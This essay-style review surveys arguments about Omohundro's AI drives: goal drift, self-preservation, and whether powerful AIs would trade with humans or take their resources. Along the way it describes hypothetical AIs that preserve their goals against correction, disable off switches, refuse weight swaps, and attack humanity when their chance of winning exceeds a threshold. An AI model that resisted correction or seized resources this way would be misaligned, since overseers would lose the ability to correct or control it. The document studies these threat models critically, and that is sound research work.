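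Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that an AGI could be dangerous without fixed goals. Its initial values might change as it learned, and any "factory settings" for good behaviour could become diluted or be discarded by the machine itself. Minai expects self-preservation to last, as a primal drive that produces others such as avoiding risk and seeking dominance. Omohundro derived self-protection from having a goal, whereas Minai infers it from animals, the only general intelligences that now exist. This is weaker evidence about machines, because animals' drives come from natural selection. Minai concludes that people should expect an AGI to behave no better than well-behaved humans and trained animals.

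### Goal drift as an engineering problem

In August 2008, less than six months after the Memphis conference, Goertzel took up the problem in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, a speculative paper on how to limit goal drift. He had in mind an AGI that starts with one top-level goal, revises its code repeatedly, and ends up with different goals through unintended side effects.

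Small side effects can add up over many rewrites. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite preserves 99% of what remains of the original goal, and nothing repairs the loss. After 100 rewrites the system retains $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original goal. After 500 it retains less than 1%. A system may lose its goal this way even if it has every reason to preserve it, if each loss is too small for it to notice.

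Now suppose that each rewrite also halves the existing error before adding a new error of 0.01:

$$e_{n+1}=\tfrac{1}{2}e_n+0.01.$$

Starting from zero, the error rises to 0.01, then 0.015, then 0.0175, and levels off at 0.02, where each halving removes as much error as the rewrite adds. Further rewrites don't raise it. A system that starts with an error of 0.5 also ends up at 0.02.

Goertzel hoped to use the theory of iterated random functions, which covers processes that repeatedly pick a function at random and apply it to the current state. Here the state would be the system's goals, and each function would be a self-modification. Roughly, if the functions bring different states closer together on average, the process settles into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where it started.

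The error above settles near zero because the repairs move the system toward the original goal. If they were based on a slightly wrong copy, they would move it to the wrong goal just as reliably. The designers therefore need a way to keep the intended goal available for comparison, such as Omohundro's spare copies.

The goal may also include its own preservation, as in "help people, and keep this whole goal". Goertzel represented such goals with hypersets, sets that can contain themselves. He thought his analysis suggested that important goals humans would want an AI to have "might plausibly be preserved". But he left open how serious goal drift would be in practice, and warned readers not to mistake his mathematical language for proof.

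He did not want to eliminate goal drift altogether. Three days earlier, he had written on his blog that play can change a mind's top-level goals and that organisms that value growth should value play. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposed combining the pursuit of stable goals with a controlled amount of change.

At the opening of the AGI-26 conference, Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, complained that the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom concern "agents no one has built" and that no observation can settle them. He proposed deleting the written statement of a goal from a copy of the system, damaging the memories that support the goal, and measuring how quickly the system rebuilds it. His main result resembles the calculation above. If repair between changes outpaces the damage, total drift stays below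 a fixed limit. Otherwise the system can lose its values entirely, even though each step looks harmless. He had worked out the theory but had not yet run the experiments.

A commenter pointed out that Goertzel's measure registers only movement away from the current goal, and can't distinguish damage from a justified correction. This seems a serious problem, because a system that passed his test would restore a bad goal that its designers had tried to remove, and they would have deliberately built in the goal preservation that Omohundro described.

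### Agents with fixed utility functions

Other researchers at the AGI conferences accepted Omohundro's starting point and studied agents with fixed utility functions. At AGI-11, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* analysed agents modelled on AIXI. Unlike AIXI, each agent could alter its own inputs through a "delusion box", and the environment could read and rewrite the agent's code.

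Ring and Orseau found that an agent seeking reward would, under reasonable circumstances, behave exactly like one whose sole task is to survive. The box lets the agent make up its own inputs and so give itself as much reward as it likes, which leaves a change to its code as the main threat. Agents that sought to reach a goal or to predict their inputs also failed to behave as intended when they had the box. Only an agent that sought knowledge did, since made-up inputs would teach it nothing. The result for reward-seekers gives self-protection a mathematical basis, at least for idealised agents of that kind. It also shows that such an agent can protect itself perfectly while ignoring what its designers wanted the reward to encourage.

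Bill Hibbard took a very different approach from Wang, who argued in the same AGI-12 proceedings against designing an AGI around a single goal. Hibbard's agents maximise expected utility. Because the utility function is an agent's entire motivation, he thought "drives" was misleading and preferred "unintended instrumental actions". An agent's decision to take resources from humans depends on whether doing so raises its utility. If its utility rises with human health and well-being, it has no reason to take resources in a way that reduces either.

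This moves the difficulty to writing the utility function, because people can't accurately describe their own values. Hibbard proposed that the AI learn them from observation, as translation programs learn a language from samples of its use. But the AI would have to be powerful to learn human values, and it couldn't be made safe until those values were known. He therefore proposed using two agents in sequence. The first only observes people and reports a model of them, while separate human-level systems handle conversation. The second acts in the world, and computes its utility function from the modelled people's ratings of their own experiences.

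In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised Omohundro's argument for goal preservation. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means that the agent will not abandon its goal for an easier one, though the goal may still be bad. The robot that refused the technician's offer to swap its weights meets both conditions, unlike the short-sighted robot that accepted.

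Meeting those conditions in practice is hard. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can prove it acceptable. Logic limits what a system can prove about itself. An agent given too much power to reason about its successors can become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes, while one given too little can't approve even obviously good ones. So an agent that fits Omohundro's description exactly could try to preserve its goals and still fail.

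### Goals and the understanding of the world

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) rejected the claim that a rational agent never changes its final goal, which he attributed to Omohundro, Bostrom and others. His main objection was that a goal depends on the agent's understanding of the world. He did not rely on the fact that people change their goals, because defenders of the claim can reply that human minds are messy and never had a truly final goal.

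Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. Totschnig points out that the AI would have to decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to hold and nobody to use the clip. A technical definition of the alloy and shape would not solve this, since technical terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A goal written in terms of phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning materials released, would need reinterpreting today. Totschnig thinks an agent that reinterprets its goal this much is in effect choosing its own goal.

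He also argues that a general AI would understand that values justify goals, and would drop a goal that no value justified. He calls this argument incontrovertible, but it is less convincing than the first, because a machine could fully understand how people justify their goals and still choose its actions by how many paper clips they would produce.

Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paper-clip AI is unfounded, and so is the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under control. The second conclusion follows more easily than the first, because if nobody can predict how a machine will reinterpret its goal, nobody can rule out a new interpretation as destructive as the old one.

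In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis reaches a conclusion about goal change similar to Wang's, but without assuming that the agent forgets where its goals came from. Dennis notes that an agent's model of the world is never perfect, so an agent could avoid every action it expected to change its utility function and still take one that did. Real systems may also settle for a good enough action that they can find quickly, which further weakens the argument that they would never choose to change their goals.

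An AGI might also change its goals for strategic reasons. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider an AGI whose utility function other agents can partly observe. Such an AGI might modify the function to influence how those agents treat it, much as in Omohundro's exception for credible threats. In a very competitive environment, AGIs might end up with nearly the same utility function. Miller et al. say their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of AGI.

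Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, reviewed four lines of objection. The first two concern self-referential final goals and the messiness of human motivation. The third comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who suggested that a machine's goal might turn out to be undefined once the machine understood physics better. The fourth is that a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover and follow objective moral truths, if they exist. Häggström judged these criticisms "far from conclusive". He thought the theory was tentative and needed more rigorous foundations, but called it the only framework available for predicting an AI's goals. Wang's theory is arguably a rival, but its main prediction is that an AGI's goals will depend on its experience, which is little help in predicting the goals of a machine that has not yet been built or taught.

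## Whether the drives lead to conflict or cooperation

A chess robot that needs more electricity could steal it or pay for it. Omohundro's comparison with a human sociopath suggests that it would steal. Mark Waser, who had defended the drives against Loosemore, expected an intelligent robot to see that stealing was a poor strategy. In slides on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro traced competition to physical resources such as matter and free energy, and cooperation to the benefits of acting together, as when birds flock to find food and watch for predators.

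### Cooperation as an instrumental goal

Waser (2008) presented *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* at an AAAI symposium in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2008. The paper called ethics an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour, meaning a state that a system tends to move towards once it comes near. Waser's reasoning had the same form as Omohundro's. Other people's help is useful for almost any goal, and people stop helping someone who harms them, so he concluded that cooperation is an instrumental goal, just as getting electricity is.

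Waser restated the argument six years later in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014). He held that any intelligence with enough foresight is guaranteed to realise that ignoring other people works only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches", and he offered humans as proof that such intelligences exist. But he also wrote in that paper that a moral sense, not rationality, holds humans in check. If so, humans are poor evidence that foresight alone would make a machine cooperate.

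In May 2008 Waser had argued with J. Storrs Hall on the AGI mailing list about whether economics was a good guide to future AIs. Waser thought research on human and primate behaviour was a better one. Hall agreed that people often misapply economics, but he thought it might be the only tool for analysing the forces that will shape AGIs. In his view, people already act more rationally in economic settings than elsewhere, and he saw no reason why builders couldn't make an AI more rational still. He therefore expected classical economics to describe the world better and better.

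Waser asked how anyone could prevent defection, since a single bad actor does well even though a world full of them is horrible for everyone. Hall answered that intelligence makes it possible to identify bad actors and be nasty only to them. He also thought people misunderstood evolution, because they notice lions hunting zebras and overlook the genes that cooperate to build a lion. He quoted Miller and Drexler's observation that ecology textbooks show webs of predators and prey while economics textbooks show webs of trade. If markets worked like ecosystems, people would drive cars stolen from dealers who had raided the factories in Detroit.

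The comparison is a good one, but markets are peaceful partly because courts punish theft and no trader is strong enough to rob all the others. Hall's own prediction also creates a difficulty, because the more closely an AI resembles the rational agent of economics, the more precisely it will compare the profits from trade with those from theft.

Hall was optimistic about the outcome. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he argued against the scenario in which a psychopathic AI suddenly becomes superhuman and takes over. He argued that people have become morally better by becoming smarter, and expected AIs to develop "unselfish genes" and a morality above the human level. He presented "Engineering Utopia" at AGI-08, and AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* listed a debate, "Artilect War or Utopia?", between him and Hugo de Garis, who thought that advanced AIs might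 care about people no more than people care about mosquitoes.

### When retaliation works

In game theory, the standard form of Waser's question about bad actors is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's points.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

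In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. If the game continues, a player can threaten to retaliate permanently, by cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Let $\delta$ be how much a player values a point in the next round compared with a point now. It is lower for an impatient player, and also for one who doubts that there will be a next round. Cooperating forever is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. Defecting now yields 5, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

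$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta\ge\tfrac12$. A player who values the next round at 90% of the present one gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by defecting. At 30%, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

This supports Waser as long as retaliation works. A machine with foresight gives weight to later rounds, so it avoids provoking the villagers.

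If the machine can take what it wants without reprisal, it gets 5 points in every round, which is worth $5/(1-\delta)$. This is more than the $3/(1-\delta)$ from cooperating, for every value of $\delta$. At 90% the machine gets 50 by taking and 30 by cooperating, and at 99% it gets 500 and 300. The foresight that Waser relied on therefore increases the advantage of taking everything.

A machine may also start weak and grow stronger. If both sides know that retaliation will stop working after round 100, nothing they do in round 100 affects what follows, so both defect in that round. Since they will defect in round 100 anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation can last longer if neither side knows when the change will come.

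On Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro suggested that weaker entities could stay safe by making themselves so complex that a rival must waste resources trying to understand them. If posing hard problems is easier than solving them, as the conjecture that P ≠ NP implies, a weak entity could make attacking it take too many resources. He called this stand-off "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought it gave both sides a reason to prefer peace. Encryption protects data in roughly this way, but it is hard to see how the method would protect a farm or a human body.

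### Partners of unequal power

Goertzel (2008) responded within a week of Waser's symposium, in *Ethics as an Attractor*. He found Waser's idea interesting but thought it might hold only among agents of roughly equal ability. An oppressed human class can revolt because its members are about as capable as their oppressors, but AIs need not be so evenly matched. Goertzel thought it easier to argue that two very unequal groups would each behave ethically among themselves while the stronger exploited the weaker. He added that a society may have several attractors, so even a sound argument that an ethical one exists wouldn't show that every society ends up there.

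Waser replied in the comments that slavery had ended because it was less economically viable than cooperation, not because slaves revolted. Much of his hope for the future rested on oppression being economically unwise in the long run. Goertzel answered that slaves had never been drastically less capable than their owners. This is a strong reply, because free workers can be worth more than slaves when they contribute their own skills and ideas, but a machine that surpassed people in everything might have little use for human skills or ideas.

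Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three routes from intelligence to kindness: practical reasons to be kind, lasting kind dispositions, and valuing human welfare for its own sake. They judged each route insufficient or unlikely for a highly intelligent AI not deliberately designed to be benevolent. According to Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Fox explained in a talk that practical reasons for kindness depend on others' ability to monitor, punish and reward, which humans may lack when dealing with a superintelligence. People who are at first kind for advantage sometimes come to value kindness itself, but according to a LessWrong summary that cites Omohundro as well as Fox and Shulman, this is unlikely in a powerful AGI because goal preservation would work against it.

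In his 2014 paper, Waser answered that many diverse minds outperform a single immense one, so sociability will always "eventually" become the stronger drive, whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. In the game above, this would mean that cooperation eventually earns more than 5 points a round. It might, but a machine that needs diverse partners could build them, and they needn't be human. Waser also conceded that a badly designed intelligence could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem. He therefore wanted to give AIs moral emotions that they couldn't modify, including a wish never to be without peers. By this point he and Omohundro agreed that designers should counteract the drives, but Omohundro doubted that built-in revulsions would hold.

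Commenters on Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010) debated another economic reason for peace, the law of comparative advantage. It implies that a machine could gain by trading with people even if it were better than them at everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine can produce 100 designs or 50 repairs an hour, and a person 1 design or 5 repairs. The machine could make ten designs in the time it needs for five repairs. If it instead trades five designs for five repairs, it ends up five designs ahead. The person does the five repairs in the time it would take to make one design, and receives five designs in return.

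The commenters pointed out that the law compares trading with someone to ignoring them, and leaves out the option of converting them into something more productive. If the land and energy that support the person could run a tenth of another machine, taking those resources would yield ten designs an hour, twice the gain from trade. Dealing with slow-thinking humans might also use more of the machine's resources than the trade was worth.

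### How likely must victory be?

The examples so far treat the machine as either vulnerable to reprisal or immune to it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined AIs that might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. He thought the drives were less threatening in these AIs than analyses of very powerful AIs suggest, because these AIs are less likely to win and have less reason to prefer conflict to cooperation.

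What matters, on his account, is how the expected utility of cooperation compares with the utilities of successful and failed aggression. Call these $C$, $S$ and $F$, and let $p$ be the AI's chance of success. It prefers to attack when $pS+(1-p)F>C$, or

$$p>\frac{C-F}{S-F}.$$

If a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed attack 0 and cooperation 60, the AI attacks only when its chance of winning is above 60%. If cooperation is worth 95, its chance of winning must be above 95%.

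Shulman therefore suggested that, if nobody could make reliably safe AIs, people should build AIs whose demands they could satisfy with few resources. He also suggested that humans credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI would get by cooperating and what it would get by winning a conflict. The AI would have to believe this promise, and it may have little reason to trust people who could later switch it off.

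Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a reason to doubt that an AI with a modest goal will seek few resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paper clips might make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck its count. Each check adds very little certainty, but Bostrom's argument requires only that the AI has nothing better to do and that checking has no significant downside. Risking a war it might lose is a significant downside, so Shulman's suggestion still works against an AI that is unsure of winning, but not against one that can expand safely.

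### Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model

In 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares tested Waser and Hall's arguments with a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, one agent allocates its resources among the regions, and the resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and it always chooses the best plan available.

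Their theorems concern a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent, possibly the one where humans live. Suppose the agent could carry out a project there that yields at least as many resources as it uses, such as building solar panels. If the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan involves extracting resources from the humans' region.

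Caring slightly about the region doesn't prevent this. Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, and $u^{*}$ what it can get elsewhere with them. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference that the region's own state can make to its utility. Every optimal plan extracts resources from the region if

$$u^{*}>u+\Delta.$$

The authors illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", whose regions consist of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, ruining it permanently, to gain one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to flip a bit. In the simplest case, it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

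For example, suppose the humans' region contains the four bits 1011, which the agent doesn't value, and the agent's own region contains 0000. If the agent leaves the humans' region alone, it must burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, and ends with two 1s, so $u=2$. If it burns all four human bits, it can flip all four of its own, so $u^{*}=4$. It will therefore certainly burn human bits unless the state of the humans' region can change its utility by at least 2.

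An agent that does value 1s in the humans' region won't leave it alone either. If two 0s remained there, it could do better by burning one to flip the other. It therefore turns nearly every bit into a 1 or burns it, so people who liked their pattern of 0s and 1s lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that agents will trade as long as they gain more from trade than from force. They call Waser's view reasonable for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They answer the suggestion that a powerful AI would find plenty of energy in space by saying that it could take the Earth's as well. Each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold around a hundred million more. Anyone who wants to show that the AI would leave the Earth alone would have to argue that collecting this energy takes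 more resources than the energy is worth.

The authors acknowledge that the model is simple. The agent in effect knows all the consequences of its actions and stands outside the world it acts on, so the model represents threats to the agent's existence only crudely. Other agents appear only as parts of the world whose reactions the agent can predict. A real system might never find the plan that the theorem calls optimal. The model also assumes a maximiser with a fixed utility function, so it doesn't address the objection from Loosemore and Wang, who denied that an AGI would be one. It is most useful as an argument against someone who accepts that premise and still expects a powerful AI to ignore people.

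### Goertzel and Muehlhauser on whether competition matters

Goertzel objected to the drives on other grounds in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. He said that Omohundro's argument rested on evolutionary ideas and suited a population of distinct AIs competing for resources, but he doubted that the future would look like that. He thought it might instead contain a "mindplex", a network of minds that are less separate than human minds but not wholly merged, with self-awareness both in each mind and in the network. He thought the argument would not hold for a mindplex.

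Muehlhauser also thought a population of competing AIs was unlikely, but he had never thought the drives depended on one. Omohundro's chess robot example supports this view, since the robot disables its off switch and seeks electricity even though it has no rivals. A mindplex would reduce conflict among its members, but the network could still seek resources that people were using. Bostrom even found the case for unlimited resource gathering clearest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Competitors of similar power might already have taken the resources, or might make gathering them not worthwhile.

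In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, the two men discussed the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's paper, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel replied that possibility "in principle" was irrelevant. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that in the actual world some goals are much more likely than others at a given level of intelligence. If someone built a superintelligence to calculate the digits of pi, he expected the world to subvert that goal and leave the machine with a less idiotic one.

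Goertzel was right that a claim about possible minds isn't enough to predict what the AIs people build will be like. His example is weaker. A commenter pointed out that some humans happily spend their lives on pi, and Goertzel admitted in the first part of the dialogue that he had no rigorous argument that intelligent systems would drift away from stupid goals.

Goertzel's other objection concerned Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, a refined version of Omohundro's claim. Bostrom wrote that certain things are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Goertzel agreed that these things are useful but denied that the conclusion followed. He thought it would follow only if something like natural selection produced the agents and eliminated those that didn't pursue these things, whereas careful engineers might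 produce agents that never did.

Muehlhauser answered that planning produces the behavior Goertzel attributed to selection. An intelligent system works out what will lead to its goals, so it will find the useful steps itself and look for ways around hard-wired rules that block them. Bostrom's example of filing a tax return supports Muehlhauser's argument. Filing is useful to people with very different goals. Nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it, but millions of people file because they can foresee the trouble that follows if they don't.

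Goertzel's next objection, to the phrase "wide range", is harder to answer. If Bostrom had said "nearly all feasible" goals and situations, the prediction about agents would be easier to accept, but Goertzel would have rejected the claim about usefulness. Money is useful for a wide range of goals, but how far a person will go to get it depends on the alternatives and the risks. Bostrom's wording supports a prediction that many AIs will want resources, but leaves open how many will find it worthwhile to fight people for them.

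Goertzel also doubted that "optimizing" would usefully describe a superhuman mind. He compared this description to a dog's view of a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but misses most of what humans do. Muehlhauser referred readers to Omohundro's 2007 paper on that point and let Goertzel make the final comment.

Much of this disagreement went back to Goertzel's October 2010 essay. The "Scary Idea" of its title was the claim that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of "Friendliness", or safety for humans, would almost certainly kill everyone. Goertzel accepted that AGI might threaten humanity's existence, but he had found no clear argument for near-certainty, so he constructed one. In this argument, an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast, and would then probably become a superhuman system whose design didn't fit humans' complex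 and fragile values. Goertzel didn't accept the premises, but he said the argument made sense if you did.

In March 2012 Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the essay still reflected his basic opinion. He recalled that Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute had defended the claim in a 2010 class by saying that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be unfriendly. Goertzel had replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a broadly human-like design and goals that looked friendly, and raise it with care. Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was common at the institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough.

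Goertzel did not think raising an AGI carefully would guarantee its safety. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) considered a guarantee unlikely by any method, but denied that the only alternatives were to hold back AGI or to plunge ahead recklessly. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. He also admitted that he was more confident of a benevolent outcome than his arguments warranted.

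Omohundro and Bostrom had still not persuaded Goertzel by the AGI-26 conference in 2026. Goertzel proposed a goal-repair experiment there, but it wouldn't test whether a system that could rob people without risk to itself would choose to trade with them instead.
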